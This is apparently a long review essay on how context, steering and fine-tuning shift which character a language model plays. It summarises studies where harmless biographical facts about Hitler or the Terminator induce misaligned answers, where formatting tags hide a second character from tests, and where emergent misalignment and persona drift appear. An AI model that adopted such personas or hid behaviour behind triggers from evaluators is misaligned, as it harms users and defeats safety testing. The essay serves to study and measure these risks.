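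The claim about context uses the same Bayesian reasoning as Xie and colleagues' theory of how a model identifies a task, with a character as the hidden variable. Suppose that before reading anything, a model gives a certain historical figure a probability of 1 in 1,000 of being the speaker. The context then lists facts that the speaker gives about himself. Each one is three times likelier if the speaker is that figure than if he is anyone else. After $n$ facts, the odds are

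$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{999}\times 3^{n}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the character. Six facts multiply the odds by $3^6=729$, so the odds are 729 to 999 and the probability is $729/(729+999)$, or 42 percent. A seventh fact raises the odds to 2,187 to 999, which is 69 percent.

| Facts in context | Probability of the character |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 42% |
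| 7 | 69% |
| 8 | 87% |
| 10 | 98% |

Although all ten facts are equally strong evidence, the first four seem to have almost no effect, and the next four nearly complete the change. A tester who stopped at four facts would probably conclude that the model was stable.

No single fact has to identify the character or be objectionable. Many people were born in Austria, for example. But once the model has inferred a particular person, it can predict that person's other views, including on subjects the facts don't cover. Harmless details could therefore lead to harmful answers.

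The calculation treats the facts as independent, which they rarely are. If the speaker has already mentioned being born in Austria, the fact that his birthplace was near the German border adds less evidence than an unrelated fact would. Real evidence should therefore build up more slowly than in the table.

### Context and steering as changes to one belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) turned this reasoning into a formula and tested it on language models. They combined it with *steering*, which changes a model's internal state directly. To build a steering vector for a personality, they averaged the model's internal states over prompts that express the personality and subtracted the average over contrasting prompts. Adding this vector to the model's state in one layer makes the personality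 more likely, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

Their formula for the log-odds of a character $c$, given a context $x$, is

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, $N$ is the number of examples in the context, $\gamma$ is their weight, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra examples lose value. $m$ is the steering vector's strength, and $a$ measures the vector's effect. With natural logarithms, $b=-6.9$, $\gamma=1.1$ and both $\alpha$ and $m$ at zero, the formula reproduces the table above.

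The character becomes more likely than not when the right-hand side reaches zero. This takes 6.3 facts in the worked case, but about 40 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. At that $\alpha$, a steering push worth as much as one fact at full value ($am=1.1$) lowers the crossover from 40 facts to 28, because each later fact adds so little.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. They chose five personalities that post-training normally suppresses: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each context contained up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant agreed or disagreed with statements as such a person would. They then tested whether the model would answer the next question in the same way.

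The probability of an in-character answer followed an S-shaped curve, and steering moved the curve left or right. Predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on data the researchers had held back from fitting. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples needed to reach the crossover. The researchers also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

The fit is very good, but the prediction was fairly easy in one respect, because the held-back data came from other steering strengths rather than new personalities. The formula was filling gaps in a pattern it had already fitted with four adjustable numbers. It predicts averages over many prompts, not individual replies, and includes only two possibilities, the character and everything else. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, another small model.

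The formula also worked on a task that involved no character, in which the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial news. So its success supports the idea that examples add up like evidence, but it isn't specific evidence that models represent people. In the personality tests, the context contained the same kind of answer that the researchers were measuring, so a model that only imitated the previous answers could have done fairly well.

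### Harmless facts about a dictator

In February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues removed that overlap in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization*. They filled the context with questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, without naming him. The answers gave non-political details such as his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. The researchers then asked the model for its name, birth year, birthplace and parents' names. In separate conversations with the same facts, they asked unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked every question 20 times for each number of facts in the context, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies.

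Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler about half the time after 6 facts and nearly always after 15. Its alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90 percent of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern more weakly. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of which have little to do with Hitler's views, Llama's score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

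The formula predicts the S-shaped curve, but a boundary at six facts isn't enough to work out how likely the character was at the start without also knowing how steep the curve is. A character that starts at 1 in 1,000 reaches the boundary after about six facts if each is three times as likely under that character as under the alternatives. A character that starts at 1 in a million also reaches it after six facts if each is ten times as likely.

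A model's susceptibility also depends on the character. GPT-4.1 was less likely than Llama to adopt Hitler's views but easier to turn into the Terminator. This film robot is a killer when the story is set in 1984 and a protector when it is set in 1995. With the 1984 setting, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44 percent of the time after a single fact and 70 to 79 percent of the time after more facts, while Llama reached about 30 percent after 32 facts. With the 1995 setting, both models stayed between 2 and 8 percent. After facts about American presidents, answers fitted a president 40 to 60 percent of the time.

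Three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and archaic bird names, produced essentially no change of character, even with up to 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that such facts don't point to one coherent, well-known person. That may be part of the explanation, but fine-tuning on the archaic bird names did make a model respond as if it were in the nineteenth century, so a suitable character must have been available. The examples may have been too weak as evidence, when given only in context, to overcome the model's initial tendency to play the Assistant.

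The researchers also made the character depend on a formatting tag. They mixed tagged Hitler facts with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then answered tagged questions as Hitler nearly every time and untagged questions mostly as the assistant. When they moved the tags to the assistant's answers, the pattern reversed. So a context can set up two characters at once, and a test that leaves out the tag would mostly elicit the harmless one.

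### Narrow examples and broad misalignment

The Hitler facts are harmless but point to a notoriously harmful person. Insecure code is a harder case because it doesn't point to anyone in particular. Fine-tuning on insecure code was studied first and clearly produces broad misalignment, but the evidence for examples in context is mixed. A referee noted in the *Peer Review File* for Betley and colleagues' study that the team didn't see the effect with in-context learning. Afonin and colleagues later reported that narrow examples in context can make models broadly misaligned.

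Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of making a model misbehave through its context: an instruction to be evil, and a set of eight evil answers to broad questions. They tested Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 3 27B on 2,000 prompts from real users, and GPT-5.4 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 100.

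| Method | Average harm score | Correlation between harm and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers in context | 17.5 | +0.43 |

The last column concerns each prompt's distance from the insecure-code training data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the model gave its most harmful replies to prompts that resembled the training data and milder replies to distant ones. The other methods showed no such pattern on average. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment spreads by similarity to the training data, and that a general evil persona explains it poorly.

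The comparison is less fair than it looks because it appears to use distance from the insecure code for all three methods, although the examples in context were answers to broad questions. If misalignment from context also spreads by similarity, it should be strongest on prompts like those questions, many of which are presumably far from code. That would produce a positive correlation like the one in the table. Measuring distance from the eight questions would be a better test.

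Their other results are harder for the persona account to explain. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. They also found that, in Olmo, the internal direction separating misaligned from aligned replies after training on bad medical advice was almost unrelated to the one after training on insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. If both datasets had selected the same villainous persona, removing that direction should have lowered the rate.

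Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and context both shift the same log-odds, so one can counteract the other. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled its context with answers from an ordinary AI assistant, such as one saying that it doesn't wear glasses because it has no body. After two passes through the training data, when the model claimed to be Hitler 71 percent of the time, these answers recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment. After five passes, when it claimed to be Hitler 99 percent of the time, they recovered only 14 percent.

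That fits a single scale on which more training means more evidence to overcome. A rate of 99 percent can hide large differences, since odds of a million to one take three times as many opposing facts to overturn as odds of a hundred to one. The form of the answers mattered as well as their content. In lightly trained models, the first four to eight assistant answers made the Hitler identity more common, probably because their question-and-answer format resembled the training data. When the researchers had trained the model to become Hitler only after a tag, untagged assistant answers raised the rate of the Hitler identity on tagged questions from 60 to 72 percent, and tagged answers cut it to zero.

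### Is the model only playing along?

The experiments with facts in context have a simpler explanation. A user who lists a dozen first-person details about someone's life seems to want a reply in that person's voice, and a helpful assistant may just provide one. When another researcher tried to repeat the experiment by putting 15 questions and answers into one message, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes commented on the exercise instead. It wrote that the user seemed to be trying to "piece together a profile or biography".

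Berczi and colleagues agreed that characters induced by context are largely role-play. In their early observations, models showed awareness of the imitation in some replies, in the first or third person, but not in others. They think fine-tuning more often produces a character that the model isn't knowingly imitating.

An advocate of the persona selection model could answer that the Assistant is also a role, so a model that plays Hitler has only exchanged one role for another. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes between playing a character and realising it. The Assistant is arguably closer to being realised, because a model's interactions regularly confirm its description of itself as an AI assistant. If it described itself as John F. Kennedy, they would soon contradict it, since the model can't do things Kennedy could, such as sign a cheque, and its users ask for help with Python.

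Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether models believe the claims they make in character. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical figures, using false statements that each figure would have accepted. Charles Darwin, for instance, would have agreed that a luminiferous ether carries light waves. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements measured whether the model internally represented these claims as true. The researchers also presented a claim as the model's own and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

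A description of the character or up to 32 biographical facts in the context changed what the models wrote, but hardly changed what the probe detected. However, falsehoods that the character would have believed scored slightly less false on the probe than similar ones he would have rejected. In Llama, this gap was about half as large with 32 facts as after fine-tuning. The table gives Llama's results for three methods that change the weights. In the second column, 0 is the probe's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

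| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning doesn't always instill a character more deeply than context does. Training on a few hundred in-character answers produced a convincing Darwin who gave up his false beliefs when challenged, often while keeping the voice. Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains a written description of a character's voice and outlook into the weights, then trains the model on the character's reflections on itself. The emergently misaligned model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and its largest internal shifts were on statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible.

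These results support the role-play explanation for facts in context, with some reservations. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible a sentence sounds rather than to anything like belief. The misaligned model was also tested on different statements than the historical characters were. Finally, "many experts disagree" is an odd test of Darwin, because a model faithfully playing a careful scientist might well reconsider, unlike one faithfully playing a fanatic.

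A more direct test would give the model a task that doesn't call for the character. After supplying the biographical facts, the user could ask it to check a set of accounts or repair a program, and state clearly that they want no role-play. The model should do the work normally if it had only been playing the character to please the user, but if its character had changed, the character's aims and false beliefs should affect the work, even where they make it worse.

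Behaviour alone wouldn't show whether the model is role-playing, because a request to stop role-playing is also evidence about who is speaking and could bring back the Assistant either way. Experimenters would therefore need to probe the model's internal state before making the request. Role-play would be a poor description of a model with unchanged weights if its internal state represented the character's false beliefs as true and those beliefs then damaged ordinary work that nobody had framed as a performance. With up to 32 facts in the context, Sturgeon and colleagues' probes have so far found little sign that the model represents such beliefs as true.

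## What a simulated character can know and learn

When Llama 3.3 70B played Charles Darwin, probes of its internal state still mostly classified Darwin's false beliefs as false. A character can therefore be wrong about things the model could get right. Historians would like to use this gap to create characters who know less than the model, while people who begin a prompt with "You are a world-class physicist" hope for a character who knows more.

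### Writing as if it were 1913

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested whether a modern model can write as someone would have in 1913, when Alsace belonged to Germany and writers often blamed beriberi, a vitamin deficiency, on a fungus. The study gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. The prompt included the book's date and either one or 20 examples of period prose.

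People are bad at dating short passages, so the researchers trained a small language model to do it, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They compared its estimates for the continuations with its estimates for real passages by calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions of estimated dates, $M$ is their average, and $D$ measures how poorly one distribution matches another. The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

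| Source of the continuations | Divergence from real period text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, 20 examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning | 0.002 |

The estimated dates of GPT-4o's text peaked in the twenty-first century, and giving it 20 examples worked no better than giving it one. After a 1913 passage about film projectors, it wrote about "wildlife and candid human photography". GPT-1914, a holdout model with 774 million weights trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, wrote less coherent prose than GPT-4o, but its prose sounded right for the period. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages, matched the period's style equally well.

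However, old-fashioned phrasing alone may fool a model that only estimates dates. The study's harder test used 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace and beriberi. For each subject, experts tried to pick the real period answer from a set that also included answers from three models. They chose the real answer 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini 30 percent, GPT-4o 10 percent and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini 4 percent. Experts would have chosen a perfect imitation as often as the real passage, so fine-tuning on some 200 passages closed much, but not all, of the gap.

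Some of the failed answers read like the work of a modern author writing about 1914. Depending on the model, up to 20 percent of the answers contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by a later discovery. Nobody in 1914 could have written that, because it requires knowing about the discovery.

Underwood and colleagues tried only a few simple prompts, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so other prompts or newer models may do better. But researchers who need real ignorance still have to train models such as talkie. The results also suggest that Bob, the imaginary character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who sincerely denies later events, may be harder for a network to simulate than that thought experiment assumes.

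### What an expert persona can add

In 2021, a line about a "masterful French translator" improved a model's translations. The line contained no French, so it must have drawn out something the weights already held. Xie and colleagues' averaging formula shows how that could happen.

Suppose a base model reads a science question and has to guess who is answering it. It gives 70 percent probability to a pupil, who gets such questions right 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent to a textbook author, who gets them right 95 percent of the time. Its chance of writing the correct answer is

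$$0.7\times0.60+0.3\times0.95=0.705$$

A prompt that makes it certain the textbook author is speaking raises this figure to 0.95, although it teaches the model no science. If the weights don't contain the answer, the textbook author has to guess, as any other character would. Telling a model that it is the world's leading expert on Kalamang doesn't teach it any Kalamang, but giving it a list of translated sentences does.

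Post-training should shrink the benefit, because it already makes the default character try to answer correctly. In this example, a model that starts at 95 percent gains nothing from being told that it is a textbook author.

Reasoning questions leave more room for improvement, because a persona can change how much working the model writes down. LittleLearner, for example, solved far fewer elementary problems after reading examples that gave answers without working. An expert persona could help the model solve more problems by prompting fuller working, and the improvement would look like extra knowledge.

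A controlled test of an expert persona should compare it with no persona and with an expert persona from an unrelated field, keeping the length of the model's written reasoning fixed. The model should also attempt each question many times without a persona. If some of those attempts are correct, the persona has only made the right answer more likely. If none are, but the model reliably answers correctly with the persona, researchers should check whether the prompt gave away part of the answer.

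### When a falsehood registers as true

Sturgeon and colleagues found that biographical facts hardly changed what their probes detected. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found much larger changes when they gave a model a conversation in which it appeared to have already argued for the false claims (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026).

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and added both possible answers in turn. At the token "Yes" or "No", they recorded the internal state and fitted a simple classifier that scored true answers higher than false ones. For a set of questions, they then calculated the margin

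$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the false one. If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1.5, it subtracts 2.5, and the model's internal state now marks the falsehood as the truer answer.

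The first experiment was a game in which the user announced that it was opposite day. The prompt included two sample questions with wrong answers, one of which was that the Earth is larger than the sun. Gemma's accuracy on general science questions then fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so the model must have used information about the right answers to be wrong so consistently.

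The margin turned negative too. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the classifier had learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. They therefore fitted a new classifier on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to recognise true answers even when the game required false ones.

They then put longer conversations into the context, most of them written by other models or people. In one, published by earlier researchers, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The table shows the percentage of Gemma's own answers that were correct.

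| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of thing the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The internal scores changed in the same way as the answers. The margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative, even with the improved classifier. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, and the character who believed in chakras still knew basic physics.

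Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains the reversal better than a change of belief does, mainly because the scores can change back so quickly. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side the model was speaking for. When the researchers added an exchange in which the chatbot criticised its own claims about chakras, the scores moved much of the way back, but not completely. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations, even when the stories were presented as the model's own writing.

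Both studies could be right. Sturgeon and colleagues supplied facts about a person's life and tested beliefs that the context hadn't mentioned, whereas in the chakra conversation the model's own turns contained the claims themselves. The classifier may have learned to detect something like "true according to the current speaker", which would normally match "true". If so, the context has to commit the speaker to a claim before the internal score changes much.

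The effect was strong in the Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion weights and almost absent in the one with 4 billion. But Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations. In Qwen3 14B, they could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because that model answered the questions about consciousness no better than chance even without a conversation. They also measured the internal state after the answer, so these measurements can't show that the state caused the answer.

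A separate experiment changed Gemma's internal state just before it answered. In an empty context, one such change pushed Gemma towards saying yes. After the chakra conversation, the same change pushed it towards no on questions about chakras, while after the consciousness conversation it had roughly the same effect as in an empty context. The effect of directly intervening on the network can therefore depend on which character the model is playing.

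### Joe today and Joe next month

A character could also be someone who is learning. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate both "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. He says it can't imitate the learning that happens in between, at least not in a way that would extend to a person who spends years building a new field.

With category theory, an observer would find it hard to tell whether the model was learning or only playing a student who learns. The subject is already in the weights, so the model can make Joe improve by using a little more of that knowledge each day. If the results on period writing are a guide, Joe's first day would be the least convincing. If the subject were missing from the weights, the model would have to learn it for Joe to improve.

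Byrnes makes the argument precise with a deep Q network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error. Suppose the network starts with random weights and plays Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, for a million steps, updating its weights as it plays. A transformer learns from the whole record to predict each next move, then plays by itself with its weights frozen.

Gradient descent trained the transformer to imitate, while a different learning algorithm improved the Q network. The Q network learned by changing its weights, but once the transformer's weights are frozen, any further learning has to happen in its internal state. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can copy play at a fixed level of skill, but he doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it uses strategies it was never shown.

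Byrnes says an imaginary imitator with unlimited computing power could do it. It could try every possible program, discover that the moves came from a deep Q network, and continue running that network. A real transformer can only settle on the best imitation a transformer can compute. He adds that 10,000 passes of written reasoning wouldn't change his conclusion, because of his argument about serial depth.

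Another participant in the discussion replied that a model could learn by imitation to run a learning algorithm, and saw no principled reason why this couldn't be practical. The rule that updates a Q network is short and stays the same at every step, but the result of applying it a million times takes up a lot of room. So whether imitation can work should depend on how much information a learner has to carry from one step to the next.

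### Training on records of learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried something close to Byrnes's thought experiment. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning programs on many separate tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action from the preceding part of the record. The loss was

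$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action at step $t$ of task $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is the current observation and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history before it. This is the formula for predicting text, with actions in place of words. Because the teacher's play improves over the record, a good predictor has to expect slightly better play than it has just read.

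The frozen transformer improved on new tasks as its context filled with its own attempts. In the simplest task, Dark Room, an agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 moves to find an invisible goal. It earns a point whenever it is on the goal square, and the goal stays in the same place across attempts. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed at such tasks because its training data contained no examples of searching.

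In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on a record of what they have done, without changing any weights. This definition covers Dark Room, but it doesn't establish how much learning happens there.

Once the agent has found the goal, it only has to go back to the same square. Squares are on average about 4.4 steps from the middle of the grid, so an agent that walks straight to the goal and stays there earns around 16 points in 20 moves, which is roughly the maximum. A transformer could do this by looking up where it last earned a point. In a related task with a hidden key and door, Laskin and colleagues found that the transformer needed to see two to four earlier attempts to score close to the maximum, which would be enough for this kind of lookup.

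The bandit experiment is better evidence that the transformer learned a general method. Each of ten slot-machine arms pays out at its own unknown rate. The rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time during training, and even-numbered arms equally often in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as its teacher, so it hadn't just memorised which arms tend to be good.

But the teacher's method, called UCB, is very simple. A common version chooses the arm with the highest value of

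$$m+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $m$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n$ is how often the player has tried it and $t$ is the total number of tries. Suppose that after 20 tries one arm has averaged 0.6 over 15 tries and another 0.4 over 5. Their values are 1.23 and 1.49, so the method tries the second arm, about which it knows less. All it has learned fits into two numbers per arm, and a network can recover those by counting what is in its context. What a deep Q network has learned is spread over all its weights.

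### The strategies were already in the records

Laskin and colleagues also report that the transformer learned from fewer attempts than its teacher did. The training data can explain this without the transformer being a better learner. In one experiment, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of the teacher's record. If the teacher needed 1,000 episodes to become good, the shortened record shows the same progress in 100, and a transformer that imitates it faithfully will improve ten times as fast.

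Byrnes has a similar objection to this whole line of work. If you watch a friend spend an hour finding the weak point of a video game boss, you may beat the boss in five minutes without having learned how to learn, because all you have learned is how to beat that boss. Laskin and colleagues ran their teachers until the teachers converged on the best play, so the records contained the good strategies. The teachers also ended with slightly higher scores than the transformer.

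Later methods have often relied even more openly on good data. Lee, Xie and colleagues, in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to predict the optimal action from a set of earlier interactions, which requires someone to know that action already. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, observe that models trained by imitation often inherit their teachers' poor behavior. Giving more weight to learning histories with large and steady improvement raised performance by as much as 141 percent on one robot-arm task. If the models had learned how to improve without limit, the quality of those histories should have mattered less.

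Test tasks have also often been similar to the training tasks. For example, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses a 10-by-10 version of Dark Room, with 80 goal squares for training and the other 20 for testing.

### Stopping the teacher early

Byrnes suggests an experiment to distinguish copying from learning. Researchers would train the transformer on the teacher's records up to a point well before the teacher stopped improving, then let the transformer play the same game for much longer. The teacher would also keep training, but the transformer would not see the later records. The transformer would have learned something about how to learn if it kept improving as the teacher did, but only the game itself if it levelled off near the best play in its records.

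One commenter thought Kirsch and colleagues had already shown this, because in one of their graphs an imitator scores far above its teacher over 31 episodes. But the imitator had probably trained on later episodes, in which the teacher played better, and the commenter agreed that he had misread the graph.

The nearest published result is in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023). Instead of recording real learners for the training data, they recorded a fixed player that already had the goal's location and mixed in random actions. The share of random actions fell over the record, which made the player look like a learner, but the share never reached zero. In Dark Room, the best play in the data earned 6.36 points on average, about 40 percent of the maximum, and the transformer trained on it reached 14.08.

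So an imitator can beat everything in its records by a wide margin. That is a real success for the method, but it may not take any discovery. Suppose the player chooses at random among the five possible actions half of the time and makes the right move the other half. It then makes the right move with probability

$$0.5+\frac{0.5}{5}=0.6$$

and each of the others with probability 0.1. The right move is still by far the most common, so an imitator that favours common moves will filter out the mistakes. Continuing the downward trend in random actions would have the same effect.

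The task with a key and a door suggests a limit to this. When the noisy player reached an average score of 1.0 out of 2, the transformer raised it to 1.74, although the player had rarely reached the door with the key. When the player reached only 15 percent of the maximum score, the transformer learned to collect the key but not to find the door. Zisman and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few examples of the player reaching the door. A learner that could explore for itself, as ordinary reinforcement learning programs do, might still have found it.

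In a small experiment closer to Byrnes's design, another commenter on his post trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running state from step to step, to imitate UCB for 50 steps. The LSTM went on learning successfully up to step 100. This suggests that imitation can teach a learning rule that keeps working beyond the length of the training records, at least when the rule needs only a few numbers. Nobody in the discussion produced a similar result for a learner as complicated as a deep Q network. The best version of the experiment would use a game in which late play differs in kind from early play. In Breakout, for example, strong programs learn to tunnel through one side of the wall and bounce the ball along the top. Removing random errors from early play wouldn't reveal that trick.

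### Learning from rewards in the context

A frozen network can use rewards without imitating a learner. *ICR-RL* (2025) puts an agent's past experience into the context of networks built to predict missing entries in tables. Across 250 episodes in three standard test environments, this approach matched a deep Q network and beat two other common methods, without any weight updates. The agent kept improving after its context was full if the software removed near-duplicate entries, and 512 stored examples worked about as well as 8,096. These networks aren't language models, but the result shows that trial-and-error learning with fixed weights can compete with learning through weight updates on simple tasks.

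In language models, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the same kind of learning that Byrnes's Q network uses. They gave Llama 3 70B three reinforcement learning tasks in its context and found internal activity resembling the temporal difference error

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the reward a learner expects from its current situation, $r$ is the reward it gets from its next move, $V(s')$ is the reward it expects after that move, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If it expected 5 points, receives 1 and now expects 6 more, then with $\gamma=1$ the error is $1+6-5=2$, and it should raise its estimate for the earlier situation. A deep Q network uses such errors to change its weights, but Llama's weights stayed the same, so any updated estimates had to be in its internal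 state.

That counts against a strong claim that a transformer can't imitate this sort of learner at all, although the tasks were few and small, and Byrnes has in mind learning over millions of steps. Newer models also gain from feedback on longer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much better at forecasting furniture sales, but only slightly better at poker, when its context included earlier rounds and their results. However, forecasting and poker both appear throughout its training text, so these gains could come from choosing the right strategy among those it already knew.

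## How context can change a model that passed its safety tests

A safety test samples a model's replies, which depend on the context as well as the weights. For example, GPT-5.1 solved under 1 percent of CL-bench tasks without the supplied documents and almost 24 percent with them. A model may therefore behave differently after release than it did in testing, even if its weights haven't changed.

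Write $r_\theta(c)$ for the chance that a model with weights $\theta$ gives a harmful reply in context $c$. The rate that users encounter is

$$R=\sum_c P(c)\,r_\theta(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is how often each context occurs in use. A test estimates the same sum, but with the tester's choice of contexts. Suppose 99 percent of contexts are ordinary and produce a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, while the remaining 1 percent are unusual and produce one in 20. The true rate is then about 6 in 10,000. A test with only ordinary contexts would put it at 1 in 10,000.

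The weights still matter a great deal because they determine how likely each behaviour is in each context. For example, the same facts about Hitler's life lowered Llama 3.3 70B's alignment score much more than GPT-4.1's. If a model's harmful replies were rare in every context that anyone was likely to supply, it would be nearly right to argue that its fixed weights keep it safe after it passes its tests. Testers therefore need to measure how much behaviour varies between contexts.

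### From consultant to ghost

If a network represents different characters differently, researchers should be able to measure how far it has moved from its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 replies. The researchers discarded replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the model's internal state over the rest. They also averaged it over replies in which the model answered as itself.

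The *Assistant axis* is the difference between the two kinds of average:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most from one another, and it was similar to the Assistant axis. In all three models, consultants and reviewers were near one end of this direction, and characters such as ghosts and bards were near the other. The similarity suggests that the Assistant axis is meaningful, which the subtraction alone doesn't show, because any two averages can be subtracted. Pushing the internal state away from the Assistant end also made the models more likely to take on other identities. Qwen, for example, gave its birthplace as São Paulo.

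The researchers then tracked this position during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. All three models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature. This move away from the Assistant's usual character during a conversation is called *persona drift*.

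Much of a model's apparent drift may come from users' messages becoming more emotional or more philosophical as the conversation goes on, rather than from the model sliding a little further with each turn. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had just moved. Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its internal state returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

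Lu and colleagues tested whether position affected safety by giving Qwen and the other models a role in the first turn and asking a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful (correlations between 0.39 and 0.52). Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But distance alone explains at most about a quarter of the variation in harmfulness. For example, a demon is more harmful than an angel, though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

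### Holding a model near the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the movement with *activation capping*. At certain layers, software checks the internal state $h$ and, if its position on the axis is below a threshold $\tau$, moves it up to the threshold:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

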